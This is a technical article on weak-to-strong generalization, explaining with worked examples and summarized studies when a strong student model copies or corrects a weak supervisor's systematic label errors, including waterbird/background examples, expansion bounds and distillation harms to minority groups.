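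That figure is consistent with the 3.5-point loss, but it is hardly independent evidence for it. The estimate counts images on which the two classifiers disagree, and when one classifier is nearly perfect on true labels, most disagreements are errors by the other. The real share could be higher, because a linear classifier could also smooth over a small group whose labels are mostly wrong. Still, most of these images evidently stayed on the right side of the threshold despite the 40% error rate in the human labels.

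Artificial errors that depended on the image did more damage. In one test, Zhu and colleagues gave each image its own pattern of errors. The classifier scored 93.35% when 40% of the labels were wrong on average, and 74.67% at 50%. With symmetric noise at 50%, it scored 99.11%. Presumably, as the average rose, a wrong class became the most common label for more kinds of image.

The results also depend on the student's limited flexibility. With a smaller version of DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on the "Worst" labels scored 91.14%. Further training of the whole network on the same labels reduced accuracy to 67.42%, although it had helped when the labels were clean.

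### Are "compactly describable errors" dangerous?

The threshold is central to an argument about AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky lists the errors of human raters among the reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a capable model trained on their ratings will learn the errors along with the task.

Biased ratings are worrying when most raters give the wrong answer. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that biased ratings should lower performance only a little, since networks can learn to read digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one. One commenter supported this by pointing out that the networks trained by Rolnick and colleagues stayed accurate even when the wrong labels favoured particular, easily confused classes.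 Another replied that these experiments had never made a wrong label more common than the right one, and that accuracy dropped to about 50% when the two were equally common.

Regular errors, such as labeling a "1" as a "7", mostly did not do more harm as they became more frequent. This seems to be evidence that such errors aren't dangerous, but it is also what one would expect of a network that reports only its likeliest class. With 20% of "1"s mislabeled, the network would give "7" a probability of about 20% and still answer "1". Accuracy would collapse only when "7" became the more common label. That explanation does not account for some of the experiments, in which accuracy fell well before that point.

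In Zhu and colleagues' bounds, κ falls as noise increases. With a limited number of labels, the term in 1/κ then grows, so some decline in accuracy is normal before the threshold, but the collapse comes at the threshold. They also trained a simple classifier on two overlapping clouds of points with randomly flipped labels. Its accuracy on true labels was 92% without noise, 89% with 40% of labels flipped, 65% with 50% and 12% with 60%.

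Errors on a group become impossible to correct from the labels alone when most of the group's labels are wrong. Regularity alone does no lasting harm: if 40% of the labels on every clear picture of a "1" are wrong, the student only needs more data, however easy the error is to describe. The digit experiments are poor evidence about human raters because their noise depended on the digit's class and never on the individual image. No small group of images could therefore have mostly wrong labels while the rest of its class had mostly right ones. The background supervisor in the bird example labels 95% of each class correctly and would look harmless by the standard of those experiments, yet a student that learns the two groups separately copies all its errors.

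None of this establishes the pessimist's larger claim. The bounds don't measure how often most raters agree on a wrong answer, and the CIFAR-10N estimate comes from tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. They also weight every input equally, so a small ε is reassuring only if the inputs that contribute to it are no more important than the others.

The bounds don't measure how short a description an error has. Experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) help show whether it matters that the errors are compactly describable. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem.

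Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. Against a consistent rule, models of four sizes scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. When he compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%, so roughly half of the shortfall below 50% remained. This contrast with random errors would be expected from the threshold, because random errors are scattered over many wrong answers, while a consistent rule gives one wrong answer exactly as often as the right one appears. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, the model preferred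 it in 90%.

The length of the false rule's description made little difference. When Krestnikov increased the number of constants the rule had to store from 1 to 64, the 86-million-parameter model's score did not rise. Whether the model could predict the wrong answer mattered more. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's score was 54.9% when the wrong answer was random and 43.4% when it depended on a single visible digit. Even with the predictable error, the correct solution was more probable than the particular wrong one used in training, and the lower score may partly reflect the model's reduced confidence in its arithmetic.

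The one exception to the ties came when a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The 86-million-parameter model then gave the correct solution 55.6% of the time, although both versions were equally common. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. These models had no pretraining, so something in the structure of the solutions, or in how networks learn, must have favoured the correct version.

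## Which of the supervisor's errors does a strong student copy?

The errors a student copies depend on both the labels and what the student can represent. This is easiest to calculate for a student that predicts a number and minimizes squared loss, the average squared difference between its predictions and its training labels. Here +1 stands for "waterbird" and −1 for "landbird", and the sign of the prediction is the student's answer.

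### The part of the error that the student can represent

Write f for the true labels, g for the weak labels and e for the supervisor's error, so that g = f + e. The student has a fixed set of features and can predict any weighted sum of them. With unlimited weak labels, training finds the weighted sum closest to g. Mathematicians call this the *projection* of g and write it Pg. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections:

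Pg = Pf + Pe.

If the features are rich enough to express the truth, then Pf = f and the student predicts f + Pe. It copies Pe, the part of the error that it can represent, and drops the remainder, e − Pe. These two parts are at right angles, so their average squares add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

supervisor's error, avg(e²) = student's error, avg((Pe)²) + student's gain, avg((e − Pe)²).

The student differs from its training labels by g − Pg, which equals e − Pe. The average square of this difference, called the *misfit*, is therefore exactly the amount by which the student improves on the supervisor.

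*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves that the gain is at least as large as the misfit whenever the student is chosen from a convex set of functions, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. A linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained network meets this condition. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

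Charikar and colleagues tested the relation by predicting molecular properties such as solubility. The student was a transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller transformers with less pretraining. The student's gain in accuracy closely matched the misfit. But in a simulation where the better model supervised the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy, so a large misfit indicates a gain only if the student can express the true function.

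Li and Cai give the general form, which covers a student whose features can't express f exactly. The student's error is then A + avg((Pe)²), where A is the error it would have after training on true labels. Its gain over the supervisor is avg((e − Pe)²) − A, so it improves on the supervisor only if the error it doesn't copy, avg((e − Pe)²), is larger than A.

Li and Cai also analyze students that do not project, such as those trained with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor's error can help such a student. For example, if the true value is 1 and the student always learns half of its label's value, it learns 0.5 from a correct label of 1 but 1 from a wrong label of 2. They prove that projection is the only linear learning method in which the student's bias and the supervisor's error never interact in this way.

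The projection argument implies that adding features to the student can only increase the part of e that it copies, and that a student that could represent every function would copy all of it. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, therefore object that the student in such theories may differ from its supervisor only in what it can express, rather than being stronger. In experiments, larger students have tended to imitate their supervisors' errors less, so capacity alone can't explain how much of the error a student copies.

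### Two features, two students

The bird example shows how much the student's features matter. Let y be the type of bird and a the background, each +1 or −1, and suppose half the birds are waterbirds. Since y and a agree 95% of the time, their product averages 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The background supervisor's label is a.

A student that represents both y and a can match these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on a, but it is then wrong about the entire minority. If a student represents only y, its best fit is 0.9y, the multiple of y closest to a. The sign of 0.9y is always right, even though every training label came from the background.

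| Weak labels | Student with y and a learns | Student with only y learns |
|---|---|---|
| The background, a | a | 0.9y |
| The bird, with 5% random flips | 0.9y | 0.9y |

The supervisor's squared error is 0.2 in both rows, because 5% of its labels are off by 2. A student that learns 0.9y has a squared error of only 0.01. Its predictions are slightly too close to zero, but this never changes an answer. The student with only y learns 0.9y from either supervisor. The student with both features recovers the whole performance gap when the supervisor's errors are random, and none of it when they depend on the group.

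Supervisors between the two extremes follow a simple formula. If the supervisor mislabels a share ρ_maj of the majority and ρ_min of the minority, at random within each group, then the student with both features learns

(1 − ρ_maj − ρ_min) · y + (ρ_min − ρ_maj) · a.

The student's weight on the background is the difference between the two error rates. From the supervisor described earlier, which mislabels about 2% of the majority and 60% of the minority, it learns 0.38y + 0.58a. On a minority image, where a = −y, the prediction is (1 − 2ρ_min)y, so its sign changes at a minority error rate of one half, the same threshold as before. The student with only y learns 0.9y from this supervisor too, as it would from any supervisor that is 95% accurate on each type of bird.

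The background supervisor's errors are a stable bias, since it would make the same kind of error on any new sample of pictures.

### When the bird is more prominent than the background

A student with broad pretraining probably represents both birds and backgrounds, which seems to put it in the bad column of the table, though it may represent one more strongly than the other. A feature is *salient* if it accounts for much of the variation in the student's internal representation. Salience matters under *regularization*, which penalizes large weights, because a salient feature needs only a small weight to have a large effect. It makes no difference if the student minimizes squared loss alone and trains to convergence.

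Suppose the student's features are s·y and a, where s measures how salient the bird is, and the supervisor's label is still a. The student chooses weights w₁ and w₂ to minimize

avg((w₁·s·y + w₂·a − a)²) + λ(w₁² + w₂²),

where λ is the strength of the penalty, known as a ridge penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a prediction proportional to

s²cλ · y + (λ + s²(1 − c²)) · a,

with c = 0.9, the average product of y and a. On the minority the two terms have opposite signs, so the student is right when the weight on y is the larger one:

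λ(s²c − 1) > s²(1 − c²).

For s² = 10 this requires λ to be above about 0.24:

| Penalty λ | Student's prediction | Minority images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | all wrong |
| 0.01 | 0.04y + 0.95a | all wrong |
| 0.1 | 0.30y + 0.66a | all wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.59y + 0.31a | all right |
| 1 | 0.65y + 0.21a | all right |

The student can reject the supervisor's rule even though it could represent that rule perfectly. This requires both salience and a penalty. If s² is below about 1.11, the student won't reject the rule at any value of λ.

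More weak labels can undo this protection. If the programmer adds a fixed total penalty to the sum of the squared errors, rather than to their average, the effective λ is the total penalty divided by the number of labels. With a total penalty of 500 and 1,000 labels, λ is 0.5 and the student gets the minority right. Beyond about 2,100 labels, the student starts getting the minority wrong. With 10,000 labels, λ is 0.05 and the student mostly follows the background.

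Random flips reverse the effect of the penalty. The student then uses the background only because substituting it for some of the weight on the bird lowers the penalty, so its weight on a is zero when λ is zero. If the bird is the *less* salient feature, with s² = 0.5, a student trained on randomly flipped labels gets the minority right only when λ is below about 0.24, which matches the earlier number by coincidence. More labels help in this case. The same condition holds for true labels, because 5% random flips multiply every weight by 0.9.

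Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse ordinary training, without a weak supervisor, in a much more general version of this model. They prove that the penalty with the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in a range where increasing it makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. So we cannot recommend a strong penalty without knowing which feature is more salient and where the label errors come from. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach the compatible conclusion that a student can outperform its supervisor if the student's penalty suits the true function better.

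Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty. With s² = 10, gradient descent learns one combination of the two features about 60 times as fast as the other, and the fast one is mostly the bird feature. A student that stops after learning the fast combination but before learning much of the slow one predicts about 0.85y + 0.08a. If training continues, the prediction drifts to a.

### Estimation noise, blind spots and slow directions

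Models with thousands of features behave similarly. Training first fits the directions in their representation along which the inputs vary most, so a student that stops training early does not copy the part of the supervisor's error that lies in the low-variance directions.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this question for linear models trained in a single pass over their data. The supervisor learns from a limited number of noisy true labels, so its error includes estimation noise, which would differ if it had been trained on another sample. The student copies this noise in full in the directions it learns, but only a small fraction of it in the others. If the task depends on a few high-variance directions, much of the noise lies in other directions, and the student drops most of it. If training stops at the best point, PGR approaches 1 as the supervisor's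 training set grows.

That guarantee assumes that the supervisor can represent everything the task requires. If it can't, the student suffers a loss that remains even with infinite data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues show that this loss is the average square of the part of the task that the student can represent but the supervisor can't, apart from a factor of one half in the definition of error.

In the bird example, a supervisor that sees only the background minimizes squared loss by predicting 0.9a. Its error, y − 0.9a, has a mean square of 0.19. A student with both features can represent this error, so it copies the error in full, and its loss is 0.19 higher than that of a student trained on true labels. A student with only y learns 0.81y, and its loss is about 0.036 higher.

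A strong student can correct some of its supervisor's bias, as Medvedev and colleagues show for two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The supervisor has few units and the student has a great many. The supervisor trains on the entire population of correctly labelled inputs, so sampling noise plays no part. It errs because it has too few units to express the target.

The student still removes much of this error. A supervisor built from a few random units can't isolate the directions that matter, so its approximation also has components in directions where the true function has none. After training for a time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−λ_k t) of the supervisor's labels in direction k, where λ_k (unrelated to the ridge penalty) measures how prominent that direction is in the student's representation. If the student stops at the right moment, it has learned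 nearly all of the useful components and little of the rest, but if it trains indefinitely, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. Medvedev and colleagues observed both outcomes in simulations.

A student will copy an error that lies in directions it learns quickly, even if the error is accidental, but it can drop a stable error that lies in directions it learns slowly. If the supervisor uses the background of a photograph as a shortcut, the student is likely to copy the resulting errors, because backgrounds are prominent in most photographs. The supervisor in the random-feature model has no such shortcut.

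### How much can the student gain?

Medvedev and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the student's error. If the task is scaled so that the true function has an average square of 1, and the supervisor's squared error is L, then the student's squared error is at least ¾L², however wide the student is and whenever its training stops. A supervisor with an error of 0.2 can't produce a student with an error below 0.03, and a supervisor that is barely better than a constant guess can't produce a good student. A similar limit applies to a chain of students, each labelling data for the next, but the constant drops to ¼.

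The student that represents only birds illustrates the limit. Its supervisor's error is 0.19 and its own is 0.0361, which is 0.19 squared, yet it classifies every bird correctly. The limit applies to squared error, which can be substantial even when all the student's answers have the right sign.

In some models, the student reaches or comes close to the best possible gain. In one simulation by Medvedev and colleagues, the student's error fell in proportion to the supervisor's error raised to the power 1.85, close to the limit of 2. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that students of this type reach the power of 2 for a particularly simple class of targets. The derivation treats the random features as if they were Gaussian.

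In a third analysis, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that the student's error can shrink at the best possible rate as data accumulate, even if the supervisor's error does not shrink at all. This is consistent with the limit, which rests on the assumption that scaling down the supervisor's predictions would not improve them. A supervisor that has overfitted noisy labels violates this assumption. Its errors are largely estimation noise, and its labels still contain most of the information the student needs.

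Wu, Chen and colleagues show that a student can always improve on the rate of a badly tuned supervisor whose error comes mainly from such noise. When the error is mainly bias, the student can improve the rate only in some settings. If the supervisor was already optimally tuned, the student can't improve the rate. Much of the gain in this model therefore comes from correcting poor tuning, which is useful but doesn't overcome what the supervisor could never have learned.

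### What pretraining contributes

Random-feature students improve on their supervisors without pretraining, so pretraining is not logically necessary, though it may be necessary in practice for harder tasks. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the answer depends on a single hidden direction in the data. The form of that dependence gives a student starting from random weights almost no information about which direction matters. With a realistic amount of data, such a student fails even when trained on true labels.

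They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is close enough to the hidden one, training on weak labels moves the student closer still. The guaranteed squared distance from the truth approaches

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²,

where δ sets the size of the training steps, G the randomness of each step and μ the strength of the pull towards the truth. The quantity φ bounds the supervisor's systematic bias, averaged over all inputs. Smaller steps reduce the first term, which is due to noise in training. Neither smaller steps nor a better starting point reduces the second. In their simulations, well-pretrained students quickly overtook the supervisor, levelled off, and slowly moved back towards its error when training continued.

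Yao and colleagues then repeated weak-to-strong training on 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two open language models. Models with about a billion parameters supervised them in judging which responses were more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not surpass their supervisors, but later ones did, and accuracy then levelled off from one checkpoint to the next.

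This is good evidence that pretraining matters for these tasks, but weaker evidence for the bias term in the formula, because accuracy could also level off when the student's own features stop improving. The paper also reports that students did better when a linear classifier could identify the relevant concepts from their features, with an R² of about 0.90 in one case. This is expected, since each student was itself a linear classifier on frozen features.

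In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) let the student change its features during training. Pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a subspace with s dimensions, far fewer than the full space has, and the weak labels help the student find it there. The student needs far fewer weak labels because of this narrowing: the number required grows roughly as s^(3/2) and does not depend on the dimension of the full space.

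The supervisor's error also limits this guarantee, which stops at an accuracy set by the largest of three quantities: the error in the supervisor's predictions, the error in the direction it has learned, and the share of training inputs that belong to other tasks. Awano and Suzuki also assume that the supervisor has already found nearly the right feature and that its errors are small and stable. The theorem therefore does not cover a supervisor that has learned to recognize backgrounds instead of birds.

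In the two-feature example, pretraining can help by making the bird more salient, which raises s. It may also improve the student's representation of backgrounds, which lowers the bird's relative advantage. These theories do not predict which effect is larger for a given model.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will suit a student. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions, and 0.34 when they had more structure.

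Unlabelled data do not settle the matter either. Li and Cai prove this with two imaginary worlds. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let the student represent u and z but not v. Two supervisors provide the labels 2u + z + v and −2u + z − v. In world A the true function is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are identical in both worlds, but the squared errors are not:

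| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best share of supervisor 1 in a mixture of labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Training on supervisor 1's labels does harm in world A and good in world B. Without true labels, any method for deciding whether a student has surpassed its supervisor must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. The misfit doesn't help, because it is 1 for both students in both worlds. The misfit equals the gain only when the student can represent the truth, and here the student can't represent v.

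But a modest number of clean labels can supply the missing information, because choosing the best mixture of m supervisors requires estimating at most m − 1 numbers, regardless of how many features the student has. If the labels are +1 and −1, Li and Cai's bound on the expected excess error is (m − 1)/n for n clean labels. With five supervisors and 400 clean labels, the bound is 0.01.

Checking whether a student has surpassed its supervisor takes four times as many clean labels when the margin between them is half as large. It also takes more when there are many unrelated comparisons to make. In a simulation that required all the verdicts to be right 90% of the time, the number of clean labels needed rose from 175 for two unrelated comparisons to 749 for 256. When the comparisons all depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 clean labels were enough. These results assume squared loss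 and a student that learns linearly, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

Clean labels chosen at random may also miss a rare group. A group that makes up a share p of the data is absent from n random labels with probability (1 − p)^n. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, so 100 random clean labels would include none of them 31% of the time. Li and Cai's formula for the resulting error weights each group by its size, so missing these birds adds very little to the average error, even if the student is wrong about every one of them.

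## Why do correct labels on the majority not correct the minority?

The background supervisor produces 9,500 correct labels and 500 wrong ones. In all 9,500 correctly labelled images, the background agrees with the bird, so a student that classifies by the bird and one that classifies by the background would both match every correct label. The correct labels are therefore no evidence for one rule over the other.

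The bird rule and the background rule give the same labels on the majority images, so only the 500 minority images distinguish them. A correctly labelled gull in a forest would be evidence against the background rule, but the background supervisor labels it "landbird", which makes it evidence against the bird rule. The supervisor mislabels all 500 images in this way, so they all support the background rule.

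### How each group pushes the student's weights

The arithmetic of training gives the same result. Let the student's score be w_y·y + w_a·a, where a positive score means "waterbird", and suppose it trains with logistic loss. An example with label g, again +1 or −1, pushes the two weights in proportion to

(1 − q)·g·y for the bird and (1 − q)·g·a for the background,

where q is the probability that the student currently gives to the label. Since 1 − q is always positive, the direction of each push depends only on whether the label agrees with the feature:

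| Group and labels | Push on bird weight | Push on background weight |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, true labels | + | + |
| Majority, background supervisor's labels | + | + |
| Minority, true labels | + | − |
| Minority, background supervisor's labels | − | + |

In the majority, y equals a, so each image changes both weights by the same amount. This can change the sum of the weights but not their difference. Minority images change only the difference. The student's score on a minority image is (w_y − w_a)·y, so its answers there depend only on the difference, which more correct majority labels would not change.

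If the supervisor mislabels only part of the minority, at random, the minority as a whole initially pushes the student toward the correct labels on average when fewer than half of its examples are mislabeled, and toward the wrong labels when more than half are.

This split between sum and difference assumes that the two features are equally salient. If the bird feature is s·y, majority images raise the bird's contribution to the score s² times as fast as the background's. A student trained only on the majority would then get the minority right if s were above 1 and wrong if s were below 1, even with the same labels. A student that relies more on the bird can therefore do better on the minority with no minority labels than with wrong ones, which push it towards the background throughout training.

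### Correcting a wrong label through its neighbours

A student that gives similar inputs the same answer can't match every label when their labels differ. If one picture of a gull has the wrong label and twenty similar pictures have the right one, the student must contradict either the one label or the twenty. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) used this observation to derive an error bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They extended an idea from *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), which studied models that learn from their own predictions.

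Their theory suits supervisors that always give the same picture the same label, and the signal-strength theorem guarantees little for such supervisors. The theory treats each true class separately. Among pictures of waterbirds, for example, a picture is *good* if its weak label is right and *bad* if it is wrong. Each picture has a neighbourhood of similar pictures. A student is *robust* at a picture if it gives the same answer to all the picture's neighbours.

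The data have *expansion* c if, for every large enough set of good pictures, the fraction of all bad pictures that neighbour the set is at least c times the fraction of all good pictures that the set contains. A set is large enough if it contains more than a fraction q of the good pictures.

Suppose c is 0.8 and a robust student is right about 95% of the correctly labelled pictures. By expansion, at least 0.8 × 95% = 76% of the mislabelled pictures have a neighbour among the correctly labelled pictures it gets right. The student gives neighbours the same answer, so it is right about these mislabelled pictures too.

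To state the bound, write ρ for the share of the class that the supervisor mislabels, d for the share of weak labels with which the student disagrees, and u for the share of pictures at which it is not robust. The theorem requires that ρ is below one half, that c is above zero, and that the student disagrees with the label or fails to be robust on at most a share 1 − q − ρ of the pictures. Its error on the true labels is then at most

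(d − ρ(2c′ − 1) + 2c′ρu) / (1 − 2c′ρ), where c′ = c/(1 − ρ + cρ).

For a fully robust student and c = 1, the bound reduces to (d − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ). Symmetric noise gives the same relation between disagreement and error, so with enough good neighbours, systematic errors are as harmless as random ones. As c approaches zero, the bound approaches d + ρ. Every student's error is at most d + ρ, because a student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the supervisor or where the supervisor is wrong.

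### Sixteen waterbirds

A small graph shows which errors have the neighbours they need. Take twelve waterbirds on water and four on land, and suppose that two pictures are neighbours if they have the same kind of background. A tick marks a correct weak label and a cross a wrong one:

| Errors | On water, all neighbours | On land, all neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
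| Clustered | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ |

Each supervisor mislabels four of sixteen pictures. With scattered errors, every bad picture has good neighbours. Any set of good pictures on water reaches three of the four bad ones and contains at most nine of the twelve good ones. The proportion is the same for the land pictures, so c is 1 and q is 0. With clustered errors, c is 0 because none of the four bad pictures has a good neighbour.

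A student that is robust on this graph gives one answer for all the water pictures and one for all the land pictures, so it has four options:

| Student's answers | True error | Disagreement, scattered errors | Disagreement, clustered errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Right on water only | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Right on land only | 75% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Wrong on both | 100% | 75% | 75% |

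Training picks the student that disagrees least with the weak labels. That student is right about every picture when the errors are scattered, but copies all four mistakes when they are clustered. The bound is exact in all four rows. The twelve correct labels don't help with the birds on land because no picture on land has a neighbour on water.

Suppose the student's representation groups pictures by bird, so that all sixteen are neighbours. A robust student must then give them all the same answer, which leaves only the first and last rows. The correct answer disagrees with 25% of the labels and the wrong answer with 75%, so the student gets every waterbird right from the same clustered labels that misled it before. This student resembles the one in the projection argument that represented only birds.

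This favourable case depends on the student's behaviour as well as its representation. If the student can also detect backgrounds, it could fit every label by answering differently for birds on land, and then it would not be robust. Something has to prevent this, such as salience combined with a penalty on large weights.

Few real students give the same answer on every pair of neighbours. Lang and colleagues therefore also prove a version for students that do so on most pairs, provided that expansion still holds without a small share of the links. Photographs of gulls on a beach with a strip of sea behind them might link the land cluster to the water cluster, but if there are only a few such photographs, a student could answer differently across those links and still be robust nearly everywhere.

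*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to "overlap" points, inputs that contain both an easy pattern that the supervisor uses and a harder one that only the student can learn. Gulls at sea are overlap points. The student learns about gulls from them, as the plus signs in the gradient table show, but it also learns about water.

### Expansion in film reviews

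Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labels a review positive if it uses "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and abstains when the counts are equal. A student that counts words could match every label using those two words alone, without learning anything else. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. They used paraphrases as neighbours, and had GPT-4 rewrite mislabelled reviews to include the word matching their true label.

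| True class | Expansion c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the errors in the class with more expansion but made no net correction in the other. This agrees with the theory, but it is only two data points, and a bound above the supervisor's error allows failure without predicting it. The bounds also match the formula only if u is about zero, which assumes that the student almost never changes its answer between a review and its paraphrases. The search used to find c may also have missed the least favourable sets.

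The supervisor abstained on reviews with neither word, so the student never trained on them. Even in its worst runs, the student correctly classified 84% of the negative ones and 71% of the positive ones. The missing labels did much less harm than they would have if the student had relied only on the two words.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) shows another favourable case. A model can drop a spurious feature by training on its own labels if the feature is no longer correlated with the true label in the unlabelled data. The model must start out reasonably accurate on those data, and the classes must be well separated. The background supervisor would not meet the accuracy condition, because it is right only half the time when backgrounds are evenly mixed.

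### When a rare group takes over training

With true labels, a small minority can have more influence than its size suggests. The factor 1 − q in the gradient shrinks as the student becomes confident of a label, so images that it already fits contribute almost nothing. At the start of training, q is one half for every image, and the minority's total contribution to the gradient is one nineteenth of the majority's. Suppose the student then learns the shortcut and its score becomes 5a. It fits the majority almost perfectly but is confidently wrong about the minority, whose total contribution is now about eight times the majority's.

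Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, call this *shortcut saturation*. They trained small transformers from scratch to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest integer was odd or even. They varied r, the share of training sequences on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and counted a run as a success if at some point the model got all 2,048 test sequences right on which the shortcut failed. Each setting had 30 runs:

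| Share r where the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% succeeded | 0% succeeded |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Making the counterexamples rarer helped the larger model. In successful runs at r = 0.9, it first relied on the shortcut and failed on nearly all the counterexamples, then learned the true rule while still getting the other sequences right. Most of the one-layer models relied on the shortcut throughout.

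At the end of training with r = 0.9, the gradient from the counterexamples was about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other sequences in the two-layer model, and about 9 times as large in the one-layer model. Chou and Hoang note that group sizes alone would give a ratio of r/(1 − r), which is 9. If each gradient is an average over its group, as seems likely from the figures, the two groups' total gradients cancel at this ratio, so the one-layer models had apparently reached a balance between the groups. The 17 is harder to interpret because it varied widely between runs and was measured at the end of training, after most runs had already succeeded.

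The result may also have more to do with learning a hard rule than with rejecting a shortcut. At r = 0.5 the shortcut was useless and the two-layer model formed no strong version of it, but the model still failed to learn the true rule. A pretrained student that already recognises gulls does not have this problem. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of the 30 two-layer runs at r = 0.9 reached a perfect score, but 15 of those later dropped below it. On one of the three other tasks, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer model.

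All of these experiments used true labels. Wrong minority labels should reverse the effect, although this is an inference that Chou and Hoang did not test. If the background supervisor labels the minority, a student with the score 5a fits both groups equally well, and the minority's total push stays at one nineteenth of the majority's. If the student instead starts with the correct rule, with the score 5y, it disagrees with the minority's labels. The minority's total push is then eight times the majority's, and it moves the student away from the bird and towards the background.

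### Distillation

Researchers studying *distillation* had documented harm to small groups before anyone studied weak-to-strong training by that name. In distillation, a student learns from the class probabilities produced by a trained teacher model, which is usually larger. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) compared distilled students with identical models trained only on the dataset's own labels. With a 34-layer teacher and a student of the same design, distillation on ImageNet raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Accuracy on the ten worst classes fell in all six teacher-student pairings, by 0.4 to 3.8 points.

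Lukasik and colleagues attribute the losses to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. They sorted the CIFAR-100 classes into ten sets by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the sets, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally even less accurate than the teacher on those sets. Rarity alone did not explain the losses. Accuracy on the worst class fell by 1.5 points in a version of CIFAR-100 where some classes had very few images, but rose by 4.4 points in a similar version of CIFAR-10.

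They found the same pattern in demographic groups. When the task was to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, distillation between random forests, an older type of model, raised average accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered it by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women.

A student can also lose accuracy on a minority that its teacher classifies well. In *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation*, Vilouras, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 50-layer teacher on Waterbirds with a method that concentrates on the worst group, then distilled it into an 18-layer student. From teacher to student, average accuracy rose from 90.9% to 95.2%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 86.8% to 78.0%. Ordinary distillation averages its loss over all images, so the student could reach a low loss despite large errors on the rare ones.

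Later work has qualified these findings. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation significantly changed the relative accuracy of up to 41% of classes, even in balanced datasets. But students often treated demographic groups more equally when the teacher's probabilities were less extreme, and some treated them more equally than the teacher did. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, trained students to do well on their worst class, and some were more accurate on that class than the teacher was on its own worst class.

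### Semi-supervised learning

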